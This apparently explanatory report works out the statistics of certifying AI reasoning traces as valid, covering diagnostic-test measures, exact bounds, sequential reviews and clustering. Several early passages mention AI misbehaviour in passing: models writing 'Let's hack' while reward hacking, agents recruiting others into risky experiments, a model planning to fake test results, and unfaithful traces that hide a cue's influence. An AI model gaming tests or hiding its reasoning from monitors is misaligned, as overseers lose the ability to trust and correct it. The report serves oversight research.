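# How Much Human Review Is Needed to Certify That AI Reasoning Traces Are Valid

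## Reasoning traces, validity and the vocabulary of diagnostic tests

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer. Reasoning models learn to write long traces during training because the extra working helps them reach correct answers. These traces often resemble a person thinking on paper, with intermediate results, false starts and corrections. Because people can read them, developers have begun to treat them as evidence about safety. Before anyone certifies that a model's traces are sound, somebody has to decide how many to read and how good the readers must be. Medicine has long faced a similar question about how far to trust a test that sorts sick patients from healthy ones, and much of the vocabulary for reviewing traces comes from medicine's methods.

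Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the main argument for relying on traces in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, can carry out a long enough series of dependent steps only by writing some of them down, so on hard tasks part of the working has to appear in the trace. Models that exploit flaws in their training also often write that they are doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring traces as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. People also read traces after the fact. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which analysed the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents and reported that some had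 recruited others into risky experiments. Korbak and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking trace is weak evidence of safety when the model can do the task without thinking out loud.

### Four properties of a trace

"Sound" could mean several things here, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for another.

A trace is valid when its steps are correct and follow from what came before. *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), splits this into two requirements. Each step must obey the rules of its domain, and the steps must agree with one another and with the conclusion. A trace is invalid if at least one step that matters fails.

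Puduppully and colleagues work with computer-generated puzzles in which a program can check every step. One of these puzzles shows how a trace can be invalid even when every number in it is right. It asks how many organs a salt marsh contains, and its facts aren't meant to make biological sense. Each manatee has 18 ilea. The marsh has 21 manatees, three more than the number of ilea in each manatee. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, so also 21. A valid trace adds glands to ilea to get the organs in one manatee, then multiplies by the number of manatees. The puzzles keep only the remainder after division by 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16, and 21 × 16 gives the answer, 14. If the model instead added the number of *manatees* to the number of ilea, every number in the trace would still be right, including the answer, because there are 21 manatees and 21 glands per manatee.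 But the trace would be invalid because it added animals to organs.

Failures of this kind were common in their experiments. They trained small models from scratch on only valid traces, then tested them on problems harder than any in the training set. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, and more than half of those invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic. That percentage does not carry over to commercial systems, because these were tiny models in an artificial world, but commercial models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a genuine error in the reasoning, about one in six. Checking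 final answers takes little effort but would not have caught these errors.

A reasoning trace is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, whether or not the reasoning is any good. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with a note that a professor favours option B, which happens to be right. If the model picks B because of the note, then writes a flawless derivation of B that never mentions the professor, the trace is valid but unfaithful. If a model instead has to multiply 17 by 6 on the way to a total, gets 112 rather than 102, writes down 112 and carries it forward, the trace is invalid but faithful, because it accurately records the mistake. The instructions to annotators in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for faithfulness, allow a trace to count as faithful even if some steps contain factual or logical errors.

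Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes as it should. In the second example, this would mean replacing 112 with 102 and checking whether the total falls by ten. A reviewer, meaning a person who reads a trace and gives a verdict on it, cannot do this by reading. With enough expertise, a reviewer can often tell whether the written steps are valid, but even a trace that mentions an influence does not establish what happened inside the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions with a misleading cue from a supposed authority. In a selected set of cases, 73% of the traces mentioned the cue, but experiments on the model's internal activity could not establish that these mentions matched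 how the cue worked. Human review can therefore support a claim about validity, but it cannot by itself support one about faithfulness, however many traces people read.

Readability is the least demanding of the four. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call it legibility and ask only whether a person can follow the text, so confused or mistaken reasoning can get a full score. A perfect proof in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, would be valid but unreadable, while the manatee trace with the wrong quantity in it is readable but invalid. Emmons and colleagues had an automated judge (a model that gives the verdict in place of a person) score traces from five models on hard benchmarks, and average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%. They included only traces that ended in a correct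 answer and did not check whether the steps were right. High legibility scores are therefore reassuring about whether people can review the traces, but they don't indicate what a review would find.

Readability also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, 2026) gave weaker models incomplete traces from 12 reasoning models and measured how well the weaker models could finish the task. Traces from the highest-performing models ranked among the least useful. Weaker models may not read traces as people do, but the result is a reason to doubt that traces will stay easy to follow as models improve.

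Most safety work is about the last property, monitorability. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, defines it as whether a monitor can predict some property of interest about the model's behaviour. The monitor may be a person or a program. Suppose a coding model writes in its trace that it will fake the test results, but miscounts the tests while planning to do so. The trace is invalid but highly monitorable, because anyone who reads it learns of the cheating. A monitorable trace doesn't have to be perfectly faithful either. The paper gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor who also knows that 2 × 2 = 4 loses nothing.

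Monitorability depends on both the trace and the monitor, and Li and colleagues show that a monitor can do badly even when the trace is readable. They asked a jury of three automated judges to grade a model's analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The jury saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer. It gave exactly the right grade 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case the model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program misjudge the space it needed and overflow its memory. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, which is false because the three functions involved all stop reading at the same null character. A review of validity is meant to catch this kind of false step in an otherwise coherent argument.

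### Verdict against truth

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting studies of medical tests, includes a short glossary of the field's fixed vocabulary. The index test is the test under evaluation, and the target condition is the disease it should detect. The reference standard is the best available way of establishing whether the condition is present. For reasoning traces, the reviewer's verdict takes the place of the index test and invalidity takes the place of the disease. A "positive" is therefore an *invalid* trace, although the word sounds like good news. Finding a reference standard for traces is a hard problem, but for now the truth about each trace can be assumed known.

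Every trace then falls into one of four cells. Suppose a model produces 10,000 traces, 1% of them invalid, and a reviewer reads them all.

| | Truly invalid | Truly valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Reviewer passes | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The invalid rate, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of all traces that are invalid, here 100 in 10,000. Sensitivity is the share of invalid traces that the reviewer flags, 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of valid traces that the reviewer passes, 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Sensitivity and specificity each use a single column of the table, which contains either only invalid traces or only valid ones.

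Someone who receives the reviewer's verdicts has to reason along the rows. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right: 90 of 585, or 15.4%. The negative predictive value is the share of passes that are right: 9,405 of 9,415, or 99.9%. The first figure surprises most people, given how good the reviewer seemed. It is low because valid traces outnumber invalid ones 99 to 1, so that a 5% error rate on the large group produces 495 false alarms and a 90% success rate on the small group produces only 90 true ones. With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for the invalid rate, the general formula is

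positive predictive value = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)).

The 99.9% figure can also mislead, because a reviewer who passed every trace unread would be right 99% of the time. The change in the invalid rate is more useful. It falls from 100 in 10,000 before review to 10 in 9,415 among the traces that pass, roughly a ninefold reduction. For a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use), this may be the figure that matters. Overall accuracy is misleading here because it ranks the careful reviewer, who gives the right verdict on 94.95% of traces, below the one who reads nothing and gets 99%.

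Predictive values change with the invalid rate even when the reviewer stays the same. In the physics collection of Yeadon and colleagues, 107 of 237 traces were invalid, about 45%. For a reviewer with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, about 94% of flags and 92% of passes would be correct. If only 1% of traces were invalid, about 15% of the same reviewer's flags and more than 99% of passes would be correct. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, make the same point about studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately. The predictive values in those studies reflect the ratio of sick to healthy people that the investigators chose. A trace review that mixes in extra invalid examples has the same limitation.

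### Two questions in one

Deciding how much review is enough involves two questions that need different samples. The first is how often the model's traces are invalid across the whole population that the claim covers, which reviewers can estimate from a random sample of that population. The second is what share of invalid traces reviewers catch and what share of valid ones they wrongly flag. Answering it requires many traces whose status is already known, including plenty of invalid ones, and invalid traces accumulate slowly in a random sample. At an invalid rate of 1%, reviewers must check about 10,000 traces to collect 100 invalid ones. The physics collection uses questions that researchers picked because they were hard enough to make models fail, so it is well suited to measuring detection but can't be used to estimate how often a model's everyday traces are invalid.

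Developers who run only one of the two studies can go badly astray, because the rate at which reviewers flag traces mixes the answers together:

flag rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

In the example the reviewer flags 5.85% of traces when 1% are invalid, so anyone who took the flags at face value would overstate the problem almost sixfold. Solving the equation for p recovers the truth:

p = (flag rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%.

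This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. It requires the sensitivity and specificity, which come only from the second kind of study.

For a safety claim, the dangerous error is the opposite one, missing invalid traces. Suppose 10 of 1,000 traces are invalid, and a reviewer has a 20% chance of catching each invalid trace and never flags a valid one. The review produces two flags on average, but there is about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that it produces none, in which case the developer would report no problems in 1,000 traces. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges that check AI agents handling transactions, describes a similar case, in which sensitivity was around 20% and the judge flagged nothing in one dataset. Its conclusion that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true defect rate is slightly too strong. A developer who knows that sensitivity is 20% can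 still rule out a high invalid rate if a large enough sample produces zero flags. But zero flags rules out nothing if nobody has measured sensitivity, because reviewers who miss every error would produce the same result as traces with no errors.

### Steps and whole traces

A reviewer can judge each step of a trace or give one verdict on the whole. Nwadike and colleagues define a measure for each. The step validity rate is the share of correct steps in each trace, averaged over all traces. The verified solution rate is the share of traces in which every step is correct. The two can differ greatly on the same data, and a developer could truthfully use the word "valid" for either. For example, if five out of 100 traces contain one bad step each, and every trace has 20 steps, the step validity rate is 99.75% and the verified solution rate is 95%.

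The gap between step accuracy and trace validity widens as traces get longer. If each step were correct with probability 99%, independently of the others, a 50-step trace would be valid with probability 0.99⁵⁰, about 61%. Similarly, a reviewer who wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, independently of one another, and rejects any trace with a flagged step will reject about 39% of valid 50-step traces. In one experiment, Yeadon and colleagues had automated judges assess traces one step at a time, and noted that false alarms accumulate with length in this way.

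Real steps are not independent, though. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing errors in traces, describes a run of 18 consecutive flagged steps that all stemmed from one early statement about sums of consecutive integers. The tool had matched the statement against a related but not equivalent claim, marked it as false, and then marked everything that depended on it. The 18 flags amount to one wrong judgement, and counting them as 18 observations would make the review look far larger than it was. This dependence also makes it unsafe to convert a step-level figure into a trace-level one by multiplication. *Catching One in Five* has a similar problem. Its sensitivity figure counts patterns of defects and its flag rate counts turns in a conversation, so its corrected estimates are only illustrations.

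The whole trace is a better unit for certification than the single step, because the claim being certified is about traces and people agree more about them. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators independently read 18 traces. Their pairwise agreement was 0.859 on whether a trace contained an error, but 0.434 on which step was the first to go wrong, or 0.643 when answers one step apart counted as a match. Step-level verdicts are still useful for showing why a trace failed.

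Even a verdict on a whole trace depends on which steps count. Suppose a model tries one approach, states something false, abandons that approach and solves the problem correctly another way. Yeadon and colleagues would call that trace invalid. Under their rule, an abandoned approach is harmless exploration, but any false claim made along the way is an error, so annotators don't have to decide how much the error influenced the result. Under a rule that counts only the steps the conclusion depends on, the same trace is valid. Both rules are defensible, but they can produce quite different invalid rates, so whoever runs a review has to choose one before the reading starts.

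### Several literatures and no agreed standard

The methods for certifying reasoning traces come from several fields and have not yet been combined into a single discipline. The two-by-two table and the rules for reporting it come from clinical medicine, and the correction for imperfect tests comes from epidemiology. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes how researchers came to apply that correction to automated judges. Researchers studying monitorability arrived at the same quantities independently. Their usual score, g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also adopts, is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. The reviewer in the worked example would score 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A reviewer who passed everything would score zero, which is fairer than the 99% accuracy the same strategy would get. But g-mean² does not depend on the invalid rate, so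 it measures only the reviewer's performance.

The paper that most closely follows the design of a medical study is itself from medicine. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) treats an automated judge as the index test and three blinded physicians as the reference standard, and reports the judge's sensitivity and specificity against the physicians' majority verdict. However, the physicians read a model's responses to clinical cases, not its reasoning traces.

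As of December 2026 there appears to be no agreed standard for certifying that traces are valid. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues called for developers to converge on standardized evaluations of monitorability. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was still describing what developers should do "once standard evaluations exist" in its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). OpenAI released part of its test suite in April, saying it hoped to help standardize measurement, but the suite measures monitorability, and a model could do well on it while making mistakes in every trace. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft framework for evaluating AI systems in the summer. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it gives organizations a structured way to build their own evaluations and steers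 away from one-size-fits-all tests.

Two proposals come closer to what is needed. Nwadike and colleagues sort claims about reasoning into levels of evidence. At the lowest level, a developer reports only whether answers were correct. At the next, the developer also supplies untested traces. At the third, somebody has measured the traces' validity, preferably by mechanical checks or, as a weaker fallback, by judgement against a written rubric. The scheme ranks kinds of evidence but does not set how much of each is enough. Li and colleagues, writing in November 2026, want every claim about oversight to carry a "licensing statement" that names the property at issue and the material examined, and marks each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. In their worked example, a university wants to know whether a tutoring assistant gives in to false appeals to authority. Their own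 experiment supports using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the trace as an account of how the assistant reached its answer.

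## How many traces must be read to bound the rate of invalid ones

The number of randomly drawn traces people must read to estimate a model's invalid rate depends on how rare invalid traces are and how low a rate the developer wants to claim. We assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes. Real reviewers miss errors, so the resulting sample sizes are minimums.

### Estimating a rate to a chosen precision

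If a share p of all traces is invalid and reviewers read n of them, the share they find will usually differ a little from p. The typical size of the difference, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). In large samples these differences follow a bell curve, and about 95% of the time the estimate lands within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to the margin of error d, and solving for n, gives

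n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

The developer has to guess p, the rate of invalid traces, beforehand. If about half the traces might be invalid, a margin of five percentage points requires reading 385 traces, and halving the margin quadruples that number. The formula works well enough when invalid traces are common. In the physics solutions studied by Yeadon and colleagues, 24 of 154 correct answers came with flawed reasoning. The formula puts that rate at 15.6%, plus or minus 5.7 percentage points.

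Safety claims usually depend on invalid traces being rare, and the formula is unreliable for rare events. Suppose a developer correctly expects a rate of 1% and wants a margin of one percentage point. The formula gives a sample size of 381 traces, which will contain about four invalid ones on average. Counts that small don't follow a bell curve, because they are bunched near zero and can't go below it. If reviewers find one invalid trace, the interval runs from −0.25% to 0.78%, which includes impossible negative rates and excludes the true rate of 1%. If they find none, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%. One of these two results occurs 10.5% of the time, whereas a 95% interval should fall entirely below the true rate only 2.5% of the time.

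Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulation. (CLT stands for central limit theorem.) They generated test results with known true rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the interval does worse in the example above, where the rate is near zero.

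Medical researchers faced the same problem much earlier. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) pointed out that the usual approximate methods do not work for studies with no adverse events, and that such studies often reported no confidence interval. Reporting in AI is no better. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

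Bootstrapping, a popular alternative, does not help here because it estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, and resampling 300 valid traces always produces 300 valid traces. Even when some traces are invalid, Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were almost always overconfident for samples under 100.

### Exact intervals

An exact interval avoids the bell curve by working directly with the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of finding k invalid traces among n:

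P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The 95% upper bound on the rate of invalid traces is the highest true rate at which reviewers would still have a 5% chance of finding the number they found or fewer. For one invalid trace in 381, the bound is 1.24%, which is above the true rate of 1% that the bell-curve interval missed. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson method, after the two people who published it in 1934.

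Software usually reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Only the upper end matters for a safety claim, so the full 5% can be assigned to it. With no invalid traces in 300, the one-sided upper bound is 0.99%, while the upper end of the two-sided interval is 1.22%. Either is legitimate, but a report should state which one it uses.

The exact method suits a safety bound better than the Wilson score interval, which Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo both recommend for pass-or-fail data because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval works well for comparing models on a benchmark, where it is enough for the interval to contain the true value 95% of the time on average. But with a one-sided Wilson bound, a developer could claim a rate below 1% after reading 268 traces and finding none invalid, even though a model whose rate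 is exactly 1% produces 268 valid traces in a row 6.8% of the time. The exact method requires 299 traces and keeps the chance of error at or below 5% whatever the true rate is.

### When reviewers find no invalid traces

The exact bound has a very simple form when no invalid trace turns up. If the true rate is p, each trace is valid with probability 1 − p, and n independent traces are all valid with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

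(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives this derivation for surgeons and credits the rule to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983 under the title "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, medical journals first discussed the idea in 1975, and regulators now require it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

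| Upper bound on the invalid rate | Traces to read, none invalid | By the rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. Small evaluations of AI systems have the same weakness. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that practitioners often build test sets of 10 to 50 cases. If all 50 traces in such a set are valid, up to 5.8% of the model's traces could still be invalid. With 10 traces, the bound is 26%.

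The 95% confidence level means that if the rate of invalid traces were above the bound, a review like this one would have at most a 5% chance of finding none. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound. To claim a rate below 1% with 99% confidence, a developer needs 459 traces rather than 299.

To calculate the probability that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs a prior, a distribution describing what they believed about the rate before the review. Supposedly neutral priors give different bounds when the review finds no failures. After 299 valid traces, a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives an upper bound of 0.99%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.64%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, conclude from conflicts like this that analysts should put what they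 actually know into the prior, because "It is better to be candid than conservative". They also warn that a deliberately cautious bound can mislead when somebody uses it as a best estimate in a later calculation.

For decisions inside a company, a developer that has read 10,000 traces from last month's version of a model can reasonably use a prior based on them to plan this month's tests. In a certificate for outsiders, however, the claim may depend heavily on the prior, which the developer chooses. Outsiders can check a count of 299 valid traces more easily than the judgement that the new model resembles the old one. It therefore makes sense to report the exact bound and show any Bayesian estimate beside it.

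A single bound for the whole population can also hide a higher rate of invalid traces in one subject. If a developer reads 300 traces spread evenly over five subjects and finds none invalid, the bound is 1% for the five subjects together but 4.9% for each one, because only 60 traces were read from each. To claim a rate below 1% in every subject, the developer would have to read 299 traces from each, or 1,495 in all, and again find none invalid.

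### Good models can fail the review

The rule of three limits how often a bad model passes, but it doesn't ensure that a good one will. Suppose a developer will certify a model only if 299 traces contain no invalid ones, and the model's true rate is 0.3%, well below the 1% limit. The probability that all 299 traces are valid is 0.997²⁹⁹, or 41%, so the model has a 59% chance of failing even though it meets the standard. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate would have to be about 0.035%, nearly thirty times lower than the limit.

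The power of a plan is the chance that a good model passes it. Reading more traces and allowing a few failures raises the power. Each plan in the table supports the same claim, an invalid rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

| Invalid traces allowed | Traces to read | Chance that a model with a 0.3% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 41% |
| 1 | 473 | 59% |
| 2 | 628 | 71% |
| 3 | 773 | 80% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 90% |

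Allowing five invalid traces is no more lenient than allowing none, because a model whose true rate of invalid traces is 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing under any of these plans. The longer reviews are better at distinguishing a model with a 0.3% rate from one with a 1% rate. Zero-failure plans are popular because they require the least reading, and they are the right choice for a developer who expects practically no invalid traces, but other developers will mostly fail them.

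*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients given the painkiller methoxyflurane. If none developed liver problems, the rate could be bounded below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 cases were expected in a group that size, so a count of zero was unlikely. The investigators added comparison groups of patients who had not taken the drug so that they could still draw a conclusion if cases appeared.

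A failed review is not evidence that a model is bad. One invalid trace in 299 is an observed rate of 0.33%, with an upper bound of 1.6%, so the developer can claim a rate below 1.6% but not one below 1%.

### Stopping when the results look good

All of these plans require the developer to fix the number of traces in advance. In practice, developers are strongly tempted to choose the number based on the results. Suppose reviewers read 299 traces and find one invalid. The plan has failed, but the table above allows one invalid trace in 473, so the developer has them read another 174. If they find a second invalid trace, the developer can extend the total to 628, and after a third, to 773.

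Each row of the table is correct on its own, but moving from row to row gives the model several chances to pass. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% passes at the first stage 5.0% of the time. Its chance of having passed rises to 7.6% by the second stage, 9.3% by the third and 10.7% by the fourth, more than double the error that the developer would report. If the extensions can go on forever, the model is certain to pass eventually. Zhou and colleagues cite the more general result that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test as data arrive will eventually get a "significant" result even when there is no real effect.

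Drawing a new sample after a failed one is worse than extending the failed one. If the developer discards each failed sample and draws another 299 traces from the same model, a model with 1% invalid traces has a 40% chance of producing at least one clean sample in ten attempts. The published report would include only that sample, and readers could not distinguish it from an honest review, so they also need to know how many reviews the developer began.

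Medical researchers learned to deal with this in clinical trials, where investigators have good reasons to look at results early. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes the two-page note that explained the problem clearly to doctors. McPherson showed that testing the accumulating data ten times at the usual 5% threshold raises the chance of a false positive to nearly 20%. Using a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings the overall chance back to 5%. McPherson also insisted that investigators write down the number and timing of the looks before the trial starts. Later methods let them choose the timing as they go, provided that the total chance of error stays within a limit fixed in advance.

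The simplest version for traces has two stages. Factory inspectors have used such plans since the work of Dodge and Romig in 1929, which the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* describes as a forerunner of the modern theory. They drew a second sample from a batch of goods only if the first gave no clear answer. A trace review could work like this:

- Read 350 traces. Pass the model if none is invalid, and fail it if two or more are.
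- If exactly one is invalid, read another 164. Pass the model only if all of those are valid.

A model with a 1% rate of invalid traces passes this review 4.99% of the time, and one with a 0.3% rate passes 57% of the time, almost as often as under the fixed plan of 473 traces with one failure allowed. The review takes about 410 traces on average instead of 473. Its first stage has to be longer than the 299 traces of the zero-failure plan, because some of the 5% chance allowed for passing a model with a 1% rate must be kept for the second stage.

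A fully sequential plan lets the developer check the evidence after every trace. Abraham Wald developed the theory during the Second World War and set out the best-known version in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The investigator first chooses the acceptable risk of each wrong decision, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide between two courses of action (Wald 1945, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*). Zhou and colleagues build on this test and explain it as a series of bets, which is probably the easiest way to see why it works.

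Suppose a developer hopes to show that the invalid rate is below 1% and expects it to be about 0.3%. They start with a stake of 1. A valid trace is slightly more likely under a 0.3% rate than under a 1% rate, so after each valid trace they multiply the stake by 0.997/0.99, or about 1.007. An invalid trace is much less likely under the lower rate, so after each one they multiply the stake by 0.003/0.01, or 0.3. If the true rate is 1%, the stake stays the same on average, because

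0.99 × (0.997/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.3 = 1.

If the true rate is higher, the stake shrinks on average. In a game with no expected profit, the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 is at most one in 20, however long the player continues. The developer can therefore check the stake after each trace and pass the model as soon as the stake reaches 20 times its starting value. The chance of passing a model whose rate of invalid traces is 1% or more stays at or below 5%.

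If every trace is valid, the stake reaches 20 at the 426th trace. With one invalid trace it takes 598 traces, and with two it takes 769. The fixed plan requires fewer traces for the same numbers of failures (299, 473 and 628), but it has to be chosen beforehand. Without a fixed plan, a model with a true invalid rate of 0.3% will almost surely pass eventually, after about 880 traces on average. Some reviews will run much longer, so a developer would normally set a limit and fail the model if the review reaches it. The developer can also stop early when the results are bad without making a statistical correction, because giving up on a review can never cause a bad model to pass.

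When failures are rare, the number of traces that must be read depends heavily on the choice of sequential method. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a margin of error designed to hold at every sample size, so the investigator may stop at any point. But the margin depends only on the number of cases, not on how rare failures are. With that formula, a developer would need about 32,300 traces, all valid, to put the rate of invalid ones below 1%, compared with 426 under the betting method.

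Zhou and colleagues report that their methods sometimes reach firm conclusions with as few as 20 observations. No method could certify a 1% rate that quickly, since a model whose traces are invalid 1% of the time still produces 20 valid traces in a row 82% of the time. Their auditor instead searches for groups of inputs where the system performs below a target, choosing each case based on the previous ones. This finds failures efficiently, but they point out that samples chosen this way cannot be used to estimate average performance. Passing such an audit shows that the system is sound throughout only if the auditor was good enough to find a weak group if one existed.

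### Traces that resemble each other

Traces often aren't separate pieces of evidence, although they have been counted that way so far. Developers commonly run a model several times on each question, and if one trace rests on a misreading of the question, another probably will too. Reviewers therefore learn less from ten traces on one question than from ten traces on ten questions.

The design effect measures how much less. Suppose a sample contains m traces from each question, and let ρ be the correlation between the verdicts on two traces from the same question. At ρ = 0 they are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 all the traces from a question are valid or invalid together. The variance of the estimated rate is larger than it would be for independent traces by a factor of

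design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The 1 in the design effect is the trace's own variance, and the rest comes from its correlation with the other m − 1 traces from the same question. Dividing the number of traces by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent traces that would be about as informative.

Suppose reviewers read 300 traces, ten from each of 30 questions, and find them all valid. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 and the effective sample size is about 55. The upper bound on the invalid rate is then 5.3% rather than 1%. Reading one trace from each of 300 questions would take about as long and avoid this increase in the bound.

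A sample with no invalid traces gives no information about ρ, because when every verdict is "valid", nobody can tell whether failures would have come in clusters. The usual correction for clustered data does not help, because it adds up how far the verdicts in each cluster deviate together from the average, and here no verdict deviates. Bowyer and colleagues found that even with some failures present, this correction gave intervals with the wrong coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly performed well at every sample size they tried.

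The developer can take ρ from an earlier review that found invalid traces, or avoid needing it by counting questions instead of traces. If none of 30 randomly chosen questions produced an invalid trace in ten attempts, then at most 9.5% of all questions would do so, at 95% confidence. The share of invalid traces cannot be higher than the share of questions with at least one, so 9.5% is also an upper bound on the share of invalid traces, which is weak but holds for any ρ.

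Steps within a trace resemble each other in the same way, and the review in *CrossTrace* (Bouras, 2026) shows how much this can matter. *CrossTrace* presents 1,389 short chains of scientific reasoning, each with three to six steps. A language model extracted them from research papers and attached a quotation to each step, so the chains reconstruct the papers' arguments rather than record a model's own reasoning. After an automated first pass, Bouras, the only annotator, compared a random sample of 150 chains, stratified by field, with their source papers. Bouras checked whether the paper supported each step, not whether the step followed logically from the one before. Of 678 steps, Bouras rated 676 as grounded in the source, two as inferred and none as fabricated.

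Bouras reports these counts without upper bounds. The bounds below are new arithmetic on the published counts, not results from the paper.

| How the evidence counts | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated steps, all steps independent | 678 steps | 0.44% of steps |
| Fabricated steps, ρ = 0.3 within a trace | about 330 steps | about 0.9% of steps |
| Traces with any fabricated step | 150 traces | 2.0% of traces |

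For the middle row, the average trace has 678/150 = 4.52 steps, so with ρ = 0.3 the design effect is 1 + 3.52 × 0.3, or about 2.06. This value of ρ is only an illustration, because the reviewer found no fabricated steps from which to estimate clustering. The last row is the safest to quote because it doesn't depend on ρ. Its figure is more than four times the one in the first row, even though both describe the same reading.

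The 2.0% bound applies to all the traces that the same process might produce. If the claim covers only the 1,389 traces in the dataset, the bound falls slightly because reviewers have already read more than a tenth of them. Treating the 150 they read as a simple random sample gives an upper bound of 25 traces with a fabricated step, or 1.8%.

The definition of a failure has a larger effect. Bouras regarded the two inferred steps as legitimate because the extraction process had marked them as inferences, but a stricter reader might count them as failures. The bound would then rise from 0.44% to 0.93% of steps, even if all steps are independent, and from 2.0% to 4.1% of traces if the two steps belong to different traces.

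All of these figures also assume that the annotator missed nothing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any study with zero events to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them and how many patients they studied. Bouras acknowledges that the results may reflect confirmation bias and that agreement can't be measured with a single annotator. If the annotator had only a 50% chance of noticing that a trace contained a fabricated step, the upper bound on the rate of such traces would be 4.0% instead of 2.0%.

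## How many invalid traces and reviewers are needed to measure detection

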